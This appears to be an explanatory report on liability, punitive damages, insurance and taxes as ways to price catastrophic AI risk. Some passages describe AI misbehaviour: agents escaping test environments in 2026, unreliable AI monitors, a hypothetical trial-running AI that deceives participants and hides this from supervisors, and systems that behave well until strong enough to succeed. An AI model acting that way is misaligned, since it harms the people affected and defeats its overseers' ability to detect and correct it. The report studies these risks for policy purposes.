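| | Nuclear accidents | Terrorism | Pandemics | Financial crises | Cyberattacks and outages | AI |
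|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest well-documented loss | $150bn or more (Fukushima) | $150bn (2001) | Over $10tn in the US (COVID-19) | Up to $10tn or more in the US (2008) | Tens of billions (CrowdStrike) | No catastrophe; a $1.5bn copyright settlement |
| Plausible worst case | Hundreds of billions | Trillions, with a nuclear or biological weapon | Over 10% of humanity dead | A worldwide depression | $16tn over five years | Disputed, up to extinction |
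| Speed | Days, then a long clean-up | Minutes | Months | Days to months | Minutes to days | Seconds to decades |
| Correlation | Low between sites | Usually low | Very high | Very high | High where firms share software | High where firms share a model |
| Loss data | Few severe cases, stable technology | Few large attacks | Centuries, but patchy | Centuries | Decades, but soon out of date | A few years, out of date within months |
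| Does an adversary adapt? | No | Yes | The virus evolves but doesn't plan | Traders exploit weak rules | Yes | Attackers do, and the system may |
| Who controls the source? | Licensed operators | Armed groups | Often nobody | Banks and regulators | Software makers and hackers | Developers, or anyone who can download the model |
| Is recovery possible? | Yes, though land may stay closed | Yes | Yes, over years | Yes, over years | Usually | Usually, but not in the worst case |
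| Who pays? | Operators, then the state | Insurers and the state | Victims and the state | Taxpayers and the unemployed | Mostly the victims | Unsettled for large losses |

A faulty update to a popular AI model would look much like the CrowdStrike crash, and engineers could withdraw the update within hours or days. Trading agents that all sold at once would look more like the 2008 financial crisis, when many institutions made one another's losses worse. Both dangers are serious but familiar, and knowledge about backups, trading halts and bank capital should carry over reasonably well.

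Nuclear power is a good comparison for a large developer that runs its models on its own computers, because there are few such companies, everyone knows who they are, and inspectors could visit them. But engineers can study the same reactor design for decades, while a developer may replace its model within months. Every copy of a flawed AI model also has the same flaw from the start, whereas an accident at one reactor leaves the others undamaged. Even so, Japan shut down all its reactors within 14 months of the Fukushima accident.

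The comparison fails for a model that anyone can download. No regulator could inspect every copy, and the developer could not recall them. Such a model is closer to a published recipe for a pathogen, though it could also carry out some of the steps itself.

Unlike a nuclear reactor, an AI agent can search for a way out of its containment. In 2026, agents got out of test environments, some of them by finding weaknesses that their developers had missed. Terrorists and hackers also look for weaknesses, but the people defending against them can usually trust their own equipment. A company that uses AI agents to monitor other AI agents cannot be sure that the monitoring agents are reliable, especially if both run on the same model. This is probably the most important difference for estimating the chance of a disaster, because a safeguard that worked against last year's agents may not work against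 this year's.

An AI disaster could also weaken whoever has to pay for it. Insurers own shares, and Trout and colleagues point out that even those that had never covered an AI system would lose money if AI investment collapsed. Tax revenue would fall just as victims asked the government for help. Lower revenue need not prevent a rescue, since the American government could still borrow heavily in 2008 and 2020. But developers that expect a rescue have less reason to be careful, and Trout and colleagues doubt that a government could credibly promise not to provide one.

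In each of these past disasters, working governments and most of the population survived to share the losses, which would not be true of the worst AI scenarios or the worst engineered plague. Governments control nuclear weapons and the most dangerous pathogens by restricting who may have them, rather than relying on liability for damages. Companies, however, sell advanced AI to the public, and their most capable models are also their most valuable products.

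## Making developers pay for catastrophic risk in advance

No one can collect damages after a catastrophe that destroys the courts. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes making developers pay earlier. If an AI system does modest harm in a way that suggests it could have caused a catastrophe, the court would make the developer pay for that risk as well as the harm. It would do this through punitive damages, which courts add to compensation to punish or deter.

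Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, so ordinary damages come to $10 million. The jury also finds that deploying such a system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each participant receives another $20 million. Weil suggests diverting part of such huge windfalls into a fund for AI safety.

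### The formula

*How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages to Mitigate Catastrophic AI Risk*, also by Weil, gives a formula for one claimant's punitive damages, S:

S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)

N is the average harm the developer risked but could never have paid for ($2 billion in the example). CP is the claimant's ordinary damages, and CT is the total ordinary damages the developer's conduct could be expected to cause. A claimant whose ordinary damages are 1% of CT therefore starts with 1% of N.

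EP and EA are elasticities, which measure how much precautions against a small harm also reduce the large risk. If a precaution halves both, the elasticity is 1. If it halves the small harm but cuts the large risk by only 10%, the elasticity is 0.2. EP is the elasticity for this claimant's injury, and EA is the average for all the injuries. Suppose the system's lies caused half the harm in the trial and have an elasticity of 1, while a misread dosage table caused the other half and has an elasticity of 0.2. EA is then 0.6, so the people the system lied to would share about $1.67 billion and the others about $0.33 billion.

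The elasticities only divide the total among the qualifying cases. To qualify, a case must be one where the steps a developer would take to avoid the small harm would also tend to reduce the large risk. A case in which a warehouse robot drops a box on someone's foot would probably not qualify.

### A simplified version

The arithmetic is easier to follow in a simplified version, which treats the small harms as a single event and assumes that the victims always sue and win. Let q be the chance of a catastrophe in a given year, c the chance of a smaller harm that reveals the same danger, and H the loss from the catastrophe. The catastrophe costs qH a year on average. If the court is to charge the developer that amount through the smaller harm, the punitive damages, D, must satisfy cD = qH, so:

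D = (q/c)H

The table uses $80 quadrillion for H, the value placed earlier on human extinction. The last column is for a developer that can pay at most $100 billion.

| Yearly chance of catastrophe (q) | Yearly chance of revealing harm (c) | Punitive damages (D) | Average yearly cost of the risk | Average yearly payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10 | $8bn | $800m | $800m |
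| 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 | $800bn | $800m | $100m |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 10 | $800bn | $80bn | $10bn |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | $8tn | $80bn | $1bn |

The proposal works well in the first row. OpenAI or Anthropic could pay $8 billion, and a developer that halved the risk of catastrophe would halve its damages. In the last row, no firm could pay $8 trillion, so the original problem returns. The developer expects to pay $1 billion a year for a risk that costs everyone else $80 billion.

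The clinical trial example leaves out the division by c. An award of $2 billion covers the whole risk only if the trial was certain to go wrong. If the chance was 1 in 10, the award would have to be $20 billion. The full formula allows for this if CT is the harm the developer should have expected beforehand. But Weil also suggests estimating CT from the harm the system actually did, which would make the damages too low.

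In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil states that the largest catastrophe punitive damages can cover depends on how many revealing harms occur for each catastrophe. With 1,000 revealing harms per catastrophe, punitive damages can cover one up to 1,000 times as large as the most that anyone can insure, and with ten, only ten times as large. For a developer with $100 billion and no insurance, covering a $10 trillion disaster would require 100 revealing harms per disaster, and covering extinction would require 800,000. The proposal is therefore much more promising for disasters that cost trillions of dollars than for human extinction.

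### Whether developers would hide the warning signs

A developer might make the small harms rarer without reducing the large risk. For example, it could train the trial system not to lie to patients but never find out whether the system would lie about its plans for the hospital's computers. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil says this possibility worries him.

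The formula gives some protection, because D rises as c falls. With q at 1 in 100 million, a developer that cuts c from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 faces damages of $80 billion instead of $8 billion, and its average payment is still $800 million a year. But once c falls below 1 in 125, the damages exceed the developer's $100 billion, and hiding further warning signs saves it money. Hiding them also saves money if the court doesn't notice that c has fallen.

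The threat of lawsuits can also discourage a developer from looking for unknown dangers and, according to Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from publishing what it finds. Weil would base N partly on what the developer should reasonably have known, but victims would still have to show what tests the developer never ran would have found.

### Whether juries could estimate the risk

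Weil suggests building up q from tests of the system. Experts would estimate the chance that the system is able to cause a particular catastrophe and the chance that it would do so if able. If those are 1 in 10 and 1 in 10 million, the chance of that catastrophe is 1 in 100 million. Adding up the expected harm from each catastrophe the experts had thought of would give a minimum for N. The jury would use the risk that a reasonable developer would have estimated when training or releasing the system.

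No test can measure chances this small. Even 1,000 test runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. Jurors' estimates could also be unreliable, because the public's estimates of the chance of extinction can change a millionfold with the wording of the question. An error of that size could reduce an $8 billion award to $8,000.

Weil replies that juries only have to be roughly right on average, because developers respond to what they expect to pay. This works only if the developer can pay the highest awards. Suppose one jury in 100 awards $800 billion and the others award nothing. The average award is $8 billion, but a developer with $100 billion pays only $1 billion on average. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, adds that punitive damages would be so unpredictable that developers might find good lawyers a safer investment than safety research.

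Weil also points out that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on some estimate of its size. Some policies, however, can tolerate a much less accurate estimate. A $10 million precaution that halves the chance of extinction is worthwhile if that chance is above 1 in 4 billion. A regulator could require it without knowing whether the true figure was 1 in a million or 1 in a billion, but punitive damages would be 1,000 times higher in the first case.

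A fixed formula would make awards more predictable. The economist Robin Hanson proposed a checklist of ways AI could kill everyone, with punitive damages rising with the number of items a case matches. Weil considers this arbitrary because it weights every item equally and many of the items aren't yes-or-no questions. He would welcome a better formula in a statute, though he thinks nobody yet knows enough to write one.

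### Whether the warnings would come in time

Trout also doubts that small harms related to the largest risks will be easy to find. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, concedes that the method fails if such harms are rare, but he expects some, such as an AI system that scams people online to gather resources before someone shuts it down. The agent break-ins of 2026 suggest that such harms may be fairly common, at least for hacking. But a system that understood its situation might behave well until it was strong enough to succeed, so the most dangerous systems could give no warning.

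Liability can work even if the small harms never happen, because developers who expect to pay for them may be careful enough to prevent them. But victims have to be willing to sue, and none of the lawsuits over the Hugging Face break-in came from Hugging Face. Large awards would help, since someone with a $100,000 injury has a much stronger reason to sue if the award could be $20 million.

AI may also develop faster than courts can decide cases. Megan Garcia's lawsuit against Character Technologies took 15 months just to reach a settlement, and a developer can replace its model several times in that time. Weil therefore wants legislatures to announce the rules before the first case. This would tell developers what to expect, but it would do little to deter one that thought its system would either work perfectly or destroy everything, because it would never expect to be in court.

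Another difficulty is that developers who don't believe in the danger don't expect to have to pay for it. Weil would make them buy liability insurance, so that they also have to satisfy an insurer, which is more cautious.

### What American courts allow

American courts generally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which is much harder to prove than ordinary carelessness. In the AXRP interview, Weil says this rule would be hard to change and doubts that courts will do it. The economists Polinsky and Shavell argued decades ago that punitive damages should make up for the times when an injurer escapes liability, whether or not there was malice, but courts have not followed them. Ramakrishnan thinks the present rule might still apply to some AI developers. A developer that defended a dangerous release by saying it could not reduce the risk would "invite a punitive damages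 award".

State legislatures could drop the requirement of malice or recklessness, but the Constitution's guarantee of due process would still limit punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few awards well above a single-digit multiple of the ordinary damages would be constitutional. The clinical trial award is 200 times the ordinary damages. The Court did uphold a multiple of 526 in *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm than it did. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it explained that this meant potential harm to the plaintiff, whereas almost all of N is potential harm to other people.

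Weil argues that a statute could reduce the constitutional problem by giving developers fair notice of what they might owe. But a statute would not remove the Court's concern about people outside the lawsuit. This is probably the most serious legal obstacle to the proposal in the United States.

### Strict liability for dangerous AI

American courts already apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting rock with dynamite or keeping a tiger. Such activities are uncommon and create a large risk even when everyone takes reasonable care. Weil wants courts to treat training and deploying AI systems with unpredictable abilities and uncontrollable goals as abnormally dangerous too. Victims would then no longer have to identify a precaution that would have prevented their injury.

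Weil also thinks that courts ask too narrow a question in negligence cases. He notes that after a car crash, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the danger to other people. Similarly, a court might ask whether a developer ran the usual tests, but not whether anyone should have released the system.

Ramakrishnan disagrees. A Pennsylvania court accepted in 2014 that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone to use. In 1951 a British judge said that people should not play cricket on a ground if doing so creates a substantial risk to others. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer had argued that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Few cases have involved such behaviour, but the argument seems unlikely to persuade a jury.

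He also sees obstacles to calling AI abnormally dangerous. Courts have usually refused to apply the label to selling dangerous things, such as guns, as opposed to using them. An activity can also lose the label by becoming common, which may happen as more companies build powerful models. A legislature could ignore both obstacles but would have to decide which abilities count as abnormally dangerous. The ability to attack power stations autonomously is an easy case, but the ability to find software flaws is harder because the people defending power stations need it too.

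Strict liability also doesn't account for benefits to other people. If a developer must pay whenever someone uses its chatbot's information about medicine doses to harm themselves, it might stop answering questions about doses, even though most people ask them for good reasons. Weil would subsidize benefits to society instead of excusing developers from liability for the harm. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change the developer's decision about dosage questions, and that no government could set a separate subsidy for every useful answer.

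He adds that strict liability can favour letting people download a model, which is a more dangerous way to release it. A hacker who uses a model on the developer's own computers may leave records, but if the hacker downloads the model, victims may never be able to prove which model was involved, so the developer is less likely to pay. Under negligence, the developer would at least have to consider that a jury might call the riskier release careless.

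Strict liability does not address harm that exceeds what a developer can pay. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with $5 billion whose system could do $200 billion of harm, and who can choose between three levels of safety work. Each of the last three columns in the table shows the cost of that work plus the developer's average losses in court. The last two columns assume strict liability plus punitive damages under the simplified formula.

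| Safety work | Chance of disaster | Average total cost to society | Strict liability only | With punitive damages, c = 1 in 10 | With punitive damages, c = 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | $4,000m | $100m | $600m | $150m |
| Basic ($10m) | 1% | $2,010m | $60m | $560m | $110m |
| Advanced ($50m) | 0.5% | $1,050m | $75m | $575m | $125m |
| Comprehensive ($200m) | 0.1% | $400m | $205m | $405m | $255m |

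Comprehensive work is best for society, but under strict liability the developer does only the basic work. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence would do better, and it does if courts require advanced work, because complying costs the developer $50 million and falling short costs it at least $60 million. But even if courts required comprehensive work, the developer would not spend $200 million on it, because doing nothing costs only $100 million. Punitive damages could lead the developer to do comprehensive work if revealing harms have a 1 in 10 chance of happening. If the chance is 1 in 100, it does only the basic work.

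### A tax on the risk

A government could instead charge each developer for the average harm its system is expected to do, as some governments do for pollution. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax. Under the simplified formula, the tax would be qH, or $800 million a year if the chance of extinction is 1 in 100 million and $80 billion if it is 1 in a million. The tax doesn't depend on c, so it works even if there are no revealing harms and nobody sues. A developer that couldn't pay $80 billion would not be allowed to run the system, which avoids an $8 trillion award that no one can collect.

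The difficulty is measuring q for each system before anything has gone wrong. Weil points out that every tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage, but two AI systems of the same size can pose very different risks. If one has a 1 in a million chance of causing extinction and the other a 1 in 100 million chance, a tax on computing power would charge them the same amount. The riskier developer should pay 100 times as much, and neither developer could lower its tax by making its system safer. Trout would use a survey of experts to set government insurance fees, which he says amount to a Pigouvian tax.

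Weil prefers liability to a tax because a jury sees how the system failed, while a tax official has to guess how it might fail. This advantage is limited because the jury still has to estimate the risk as it appeared before the failure. The tax official has to make the same estimate, with only somewhat worse evidence.

| Approach | What someone must know | Does it need a smaller harm first? |
|---|---|---|
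| Punitive damages for catastrophic risk | The chance and size of the catastrophe, the chance of the smaller harm, and how closely the two are connected | Yes |
| Strict liability for abnormally dangerous AI | Which systems qualify, and whether one caused the harm | No, but it reaches only harm that has happened |
| Tax equal to expected harm | The chance and size of the catastrophe for each system | No |

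All three would work poorly if developers moved to countries that had not adopted them. Weil notes that victims may struggle to enforce a judgment against a foreign developer with few local assets, and that the law often shields governments from lawsuits.

None of these approaches appears to be in force for AI. Ramakrishnan treats strict liability for abnormally dangerous AI as a proposal and cites a July 2026 manuscript in which Weil was still arguing for it. The EU's new Product Liability Directive comes closest to strict liability, but it applies only to defective products and does not charge anyone for a catastrophe that might have happened. In the United States, state legislatures are the most likely to act first because liability law is mostly state law, but Congress could stop them. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) opposed a proposed ten-year federal moratorium on state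 AI regulation.

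## Sharing losses across the industry and the state

No court or tax office can take more from a developer than the developer owns. Several proposals therefore add money from insurers, rival developers, investors or taxpayers. This money helps victims, but it makes disasters less likely only if the people providing it can see how careful each developer is and charge less careful developers more.

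### Compulsory insurance

Massachusetts made drivers buy liability insurance in 1927, and every other state except New Hampshire eventually followed, according to CSIS. A similar law for AI would forbid developers to run certain systems without insurance. Once a court or a settlement had established what a developer owed, the insurer would pay victims up to the policy's limit, or nothing if an exclusion applied.

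An insurer also pays nothing if its customer isn't liable. The Institute for Law & AI's *Liability and Insurance Comments* (2025) criticise a draft report to California's government for implying that insurance alone would make companies bear the costs they cause.

In his 2025 study, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout describes how such a law could go wrong. If it required every company that builds or uses AI to carry about $100 million of cover for all kinds of accident, insurers would compete for the business, spread their attention over thousands of customers and exclude the worst disasters. Google and Microsoft would satisfy the law through their own captive insurers, which would add no outside money or scrutiny. Trout would instead require a few large developers to buy much larger policies that cover only catastrophes, and would not let them use captives.

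That cover might be very expensive. If insurers cover catastrophic AI risk at all, Trout expects them to charge more than 10% of the policy limit each year. A typical cyber policy costs 0.05% to 0.5%. For $100 million of cover, the AI premium would be more than $10 million a year, compared with $50,000 to $500,000 for cyber. A start-up with $2 million couldn't afford the AI premium, so the law would shut it out of the market.

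### A mutual owned by developers

A mutual is an insurer owned by its customers. AI developers would pay premiums into a shared company, which would compensate the victims if a member caused a disaster. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, considers this the best arrangement for catastrophic risk. The members understand the technology better than an ordinary insurer does, and each has a reason to complain if another member's carelessness puts their shared money at risk.

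With only about five members, a mutual can't rely on losses averaging out. If each member had a 1% chance of a disaster in a given year, the mutual would face one about every 20 years on average and might then lose everything at once. Trout accepts that pooling works poorly for such risks. He expects the benefit to come from inspections, shared safety research and pressure from other members.

His model is the American nuclear industry, which has a mutual called Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. That mutual covers the plant owners' own losses, while a separate company, American Nuclear Insurers, covers what they owe the public. The separate company employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts each premium based on what the inspectors find. The nuclear industry is therefore good evidence that a specialised insurer can examine a few dangerous businesses closely, but weaker evidence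 that competitors will do so through a mutual that pays outside victims.

A mutual could discourage safety improvements under a negligence rule. Because courts often judge care by industry standards, members might save money by keeping those standards low. Trout therefore prefers strict liability, under which meeting a low standard is no defence.

American competition law may be less of an obstacle than it seems, because the McCarran-Ferguson Act exempts insurers from much of it. The ban on boycotts still applies, so the mutual could not arbitrarily shut out a new developer. If developers refused to form a mutual, Trout would consider requiring them to buy cover and insurers to offer it through a joint company.

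### Making rivals pay

When an insurer goes bankrupt in an American state, the other insurers in the state pay its customers, up to a limit, through a guaranty association. In *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, Friedman proposes something similar for AI, which he calls shared residual liability. If a developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay all the damages, the other leading developers would have to pay the rest, with the riskiest paying the largest shares.

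Developers would pay nothing in advance, but the threat of a later bill would give them a reason to monitor each other, share safety tools and perhaps set up a mutual insurer. Friedman thinks this threat could also slow the race between them, since a reckless competitor would become a financial danger as well as a commercial one.

The scheme barely changes the incentives of the developer that causes the disaster, which still loses only what it owns. Its rivals would have to persuade it to be careful, and they may have no right to inspect its systems or stop a release. Friedman suggests measuring riskiness partly by computing power and AI revenue, but a developer can't reduce either by testing its models better. A formula that used only those measures would charge a careful developer as much as a careless one of the same size.

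Rivals may also have less money just when victims need it. If the disaster frightened customers and investors away from AI, every developer would lose value at once. A large bill could then bankrupt a second developer, which would leave more for the others to pay.

### Catastrophe bonds

Daniel Reti and Gabriel Weil, writing in AI Frontiers, propose that developers issue catastrophe bonds, which would put investors' money in place before any disaster. A separate company would hold the money in safe assets and use it to compensate victims if the specified disaster happened. The developer would pay the investors a yearly return.

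The bonds would be expensive for a developer because no one knows much about the risk. Reti and Weil assume that investors would lose an average of 2% of their money a year and would demand four to six times that amount on top, so the developer would pay 10% to 14% of the cover each year. A billion dollars of cover would cost $100 million to $140 million a year, although the average annual loss would be $20 million. If five developers each spent $10 million a year, the bonds could provide $350 million to $500 million of cover. The market might grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years, according to AI Frontiers.

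The contract also has to define what kind of disaster triggers payment. Paying only after a court awards damages would be accurate but slow. Paying after a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources, would be quick but might miss the disaster that actually happened. Paying when losses across the whole industry pass a threshold would avoid arguments over blame, but it would let a careless developer share its costs with careful ones.

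Reti and Weil would make each developer's payments depend on an independent index of its safety, which they compare to a credit rating. CSIS reports that Weil has criticised plans for AI developers to choose and pay their own safety verifiers, because banks shopped around for favourable credit ratings before the 2008 crisis. Developers could do the same with the index if they chose and paid the people who compile it.

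Trout and colleagues are less optimistic about bonds. They point out that bonds supply only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber insurance market, and that investors know far less about an AI system than its developer does. Many investors also own technology shares, so they would lose money on both after an AI disaster.

### Government as insurer of last resort

Governments can raise far more than any of these groups. Trout proposed in 2024 that the American government require AI developers to buy disaster insurance from it. Developers would pay a fee for each training run that used more than a set amount of computing power. In return, the government would pay for damage beyond what private insurers could cover.

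Trout wants the fee to depend on the risk, so that AI developers can lower their fees by reducing the risk. A government agency would estimate how bad various disasters would be, and experts, including the developers' own, would estimate in a yearly survey how likely each disaster is. Nuclear operators once paid the government a fee based on their plants' maximum power, which gave them no reason to be more careful after choosing the size of the plant.

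Developers have a reason to lie in such a survey. To counter this, Trout proposes a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, in which respondents give their own answer and predict what others will answer. They earn more for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. For example, if 30% of the experts put the risk at 1 in 1,000 but the group expected only 10% to do so, that answer earns a reward. In theory, respondents do best by being honest if they expect most of the others to be honest too. The government could also ignore a developer's own estimate when setting that developer's fee.

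The method rewards experts for honesty, but honest experts can all be wrong about a disaster that has never happened. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing, though he says the available studies support the theory.

He would spend some of the fees on safety research through a matching scheme called quadratic financing. To find a project's total funding, the government adds up the square roots of the private contributions and squares the result. If four developers give $1 million each, the project gets $16 million, including $12 million from the government, but if one developer gives $4 million, the government adds nothing. The formula favours research that several developers want but that each might otherwise leave the others to fund.

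In a footnote, Trout admits that governments are also judgment-proof against existential risks. The usual financial argument for charging fees is that the government will otherwise face a large bill later, but this doesn't apply if no government survives to pay it. His scheme can still make developers pay for the risk of extinction, because they pay before training the model. But for that risk, the fee is a tax and the promised compensation is worthless. Trout and colleagues also accept that no institution can insure against extinction, though they think covering smaller disasters with similar causes might help prevent it.

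### One $200 billion loss

To see how these schemes could work together, suppose a developer's agents damage computer systems in thousands of companies and hospitals, causing $200 billion of losses. Courts hold the developer liable for $170 billion. The remaining $30 billion falls on people with no legal claim, such as workers who lose wages because a factory their employer supplies has closed.

The limits in the table are invented, but some follow published suggestions. CSIS describes a rough proposal by Trout and colleagues with about $500 million of private insurance and an industry pool in the low tens of billions of dollars. The $5 billion from bonds is the most that Reti and Weil expect the whole market to provide within years, so it is high for one developer.

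| Source of money | When it pays | Amount | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's deductible, the part it must pay itself | First | $1bn | $1bn |
| Compulsory commercial insurance | Above $1bn | $0.5bn | $1.5bn |
| The developers' mutual | When the commercial policy runs out | $18.5bn | $20bn |
| Catastrophe bonds | If the disaster fits the contract | $5bn | $25bn |
| The developer's remaining assets | When its cover runs out | $45bn | $70bn |
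| Four rivals | When the developer is bankrupt | $40bn | $110bn |
| The government | When the rivals reach their legal limit | $50bn | $160bn |
| Nobody | | $40bn | $200bn |

Victims still lack $40 billion, of which courts awarded $10 billion and nobody was liable for the other $30 billion. If the disaster halved what the rivals could pay and did not meet the bonds' terms for a payout, the gap would grow to $65 billion. Many of the victims who were paid would have waited for a bankruptcy court to sell the developer's assets.

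The government might recover its $50 billion by charging developers more afterwards. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) explains that the American terrorism insurance programme does this through surcharges on premiums. But the law requires the government to recover the money only when total insured losses stay below a threshold, so taxpayers could bear the cost of the largest attacks. AI developers might also have little money left for surcharges after a disaster of this size.

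### How cover changes the developer's care

The $200 billion disaster costs this developer $46 billion, which is everything it has. Under the care curve used earlier, a firm with less than $50 billion to lose spends nothing on care, which leaves a 2% chance of disaster. Cover at a fixed price doesn't change this, but cover that gets cheaper as the developer becomes more careful can make it act as though it had more to lose.

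| Harm covered at a price that reflects care | Spending on care | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| None | nothing | 2% |
| $24bn from insurers, the mutual and bonds | $0.34bn | 1.4% |
| That $24bn and the government's $50bn | $0.88bn | 0.83% |
| All the harm the developer can't pay for | $1.4bn | 0.5% |

The last row shows the ideal for society. A government fee can achieve it even if the government pays out only $50 billion, because the government can charge for harm it won't compensate.

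Insurance is more dangerous when it covers losses that the developer could have paid itself, because it weakens the developer's incentive to prevent them. A precaution that cuts the chance of a $20 billion disaster by one percentage point saves an uninsured developer $200 million on average. If the developer has bought the cover shown in the table at a fixed price, the same precaution saves it only $10 million, because it pays no more than the $1 billion deductible. Insurers can limit this moral hazard only by monitoring the developer's precautions or by leaving it with more of the loss.

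The effect of a free government backstop depends on how large losses must be before it starts. In the example, the government pays only after the developer has lost everything, so the backstop doesn't reduce the developer's own incentive to be careful. If it started at $25 billion, it would protect the developer's remaining $45 billion, and the developer would have only $1 billion at stake. Even a backstop that starts late can make others less watchful, such as lenders and customers who would otherwise worry about a collapse. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that the terrorism programme, which they call a straight subsidy, has encouraged risk-taking.

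### Whether insurers make their customers safer

Trout (2025) weighs moral hazard against the inspections, safety conditions and risk-based prices that make customers more careful. He expects insurance to improve safety most often when customers had too little reason to take care before they were insured, as judgment-proof firms do, and when a specialised insurer or mutual has a lot of money at risk.

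Trout finds that insurance against small, frequent pollution sometimes increases the harm, while insurance against rare, severe accidents such as leaking storage tanks seems to reduce it. An American study found that motorists who agreed to let their insurer monitor them were already safer than average and became 30% safer still. But insurers can record a driver's braking much more easily than they can judge whether an AI system is hiding a dangerous ability.

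Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, draw the opposite lesson from cyber insurance. In 2012, American officials hoped insurers would discover which security measures worked and offer discounts for using them. Most insurers instead set prices by a company's revenue and industry, and checked its security with long questionnaires. A company could truthfully answer that it encrypted its data even if it encrypted it badly. Insurers also failed to foresee a surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020.

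Liability insurance can conceal danger, because an insurer can reduce its losses by making it harder to prove that its customer was at fault, as well as by preventing accidents. Schwarcz and Wolff warn that cyber insurers may avoid collecting detailed reports because victims could use them in court. They conclude that only safety rules imposed before harm occurs are likely to change developers' behaviour much.

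Trout replies that cyber insurers have improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously and agree on some basic requirements, such as a second login step. He argues that even a crude premium can help, because a premium based on size rises as a company does more of a risky activity. He adds that insurers can test a live AI system for dangerous behaviour quite cheaply, which nobody could do with a nuclear reactor.

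Trout's most striking evidence is that nuclear insurers in the 1970s predicted the rate of serious incidents better than the government did. The insurers expected about one in every 400 years of a reactor's operation, which turned out to be roughly right, while the estimate in the latest government report at the time was one in 20,000. But a single good forecast doesn't show that insurers made reactors safer, and government inspectors were working at the same plants. Trout did this research before he joined AIUC.

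The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Trout agrees that ordinary insurers won't do enough without new laws, and Schwarcz and Wolff's evidence comes from a competitive market with many customers. Schwarcz and Wolff are probably the better guide to the policies that hospitals and shops will buy. A specialised insurer with five developers as customers could inspect them much more closely, but it would have to keep up with models that change far faster than nuclear reactors.

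Insurers could also practise on disasters that haven't happened. Each year the US Treasury describes an imaginary terrorist attack and makes insurers estimate their losses. In the 2026 scenario, a hijacked cargo plane destroys data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider. Carpenter and colleagues want a similar exercise for AI. It would be cheap, since the whole terrorism programme costs $4 million to $7 million a year. The estimates could still be badly wrong, especially if one AI failure set off others, but insurers and officials would learn which losses nobody had planned for.

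### What governments have adopted

By late 2026, no government appeared to have adopted a developers' mutual, shared residual liability or a risk-priced backstop for AI. CSIS wants Congress to prepare a backstop like the nuclear scheme but delay it until there is better data on losses. The law would have to define in advance which AI failures it covers and who decides, or victims could wait years while lawyers argued.

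Proposals differ on whether to strengthen or weaken the liability that insurance depends on. The Future of Life Institute (2026) published a model bill that would make the largest AI developers strictly liable, on the grounds that victims can't see the evidence they would need to prove negligence. In Illinois, OpenAI backed a bill that would limit when victims can sue over disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or destroy $1 billion of property. According to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026), the bill would protect a developer that had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety reports. Unlike the cap on nuclear operators' liability, which comes with billions of dollars for victims, this reporting requirement would not provide any compensation.

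California's 2025 law on advanced AI requires large developers to report their risks and safeguards. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) point out in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that the law does not focus on liability for harm and limits financial penalties to $1 million. Connecticut has passed a law that could help insurers more directly. From July 2027, the state will license up to five independent organisations to check AI systems, and courts will give their findings weight as evidence. Companies can choose whether to take part. CSIS supports the idea, but its report received funding from Fathom, the non-profit that developed the idea.

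China has gone further in using the state to expand insurance. In March 2026, four government bodies issued guidelines for a national system of risk reserves to support insurance in AI and other favoured industries, starting in three regions. The guidelines aim to help companies adopt the technology faster. If the reserves make cover cheap for careless companies as well as careful ones, they could increase the risk they are meant to absorb.

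## Safety regulation in place of, or alongside, liability

Insurance, bonds and government backstops mostly pay after something has gone wrong. Safety regulation requires a developer to take precautions beforehand, such as testing a model before releasing it, and it applies even if the developer could never pay for a disaster. But a regulator that misunderstands the danger can require the wrong precautions, so regulation isn't necessarily better than liability.

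### When regulation works better than liability

Shavell (1983; journal version 1984) argued in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* that the choice between liability and regulation should depend on whether firms or the government know more about the risk, whether firms could pay for the harm, whether victims would sue, and how much each system costs to run. Shavell thought existing law broadly fit these criteria, since courts deal with most ordinary accidents while direct rules cover serious dangers to health and the environment.

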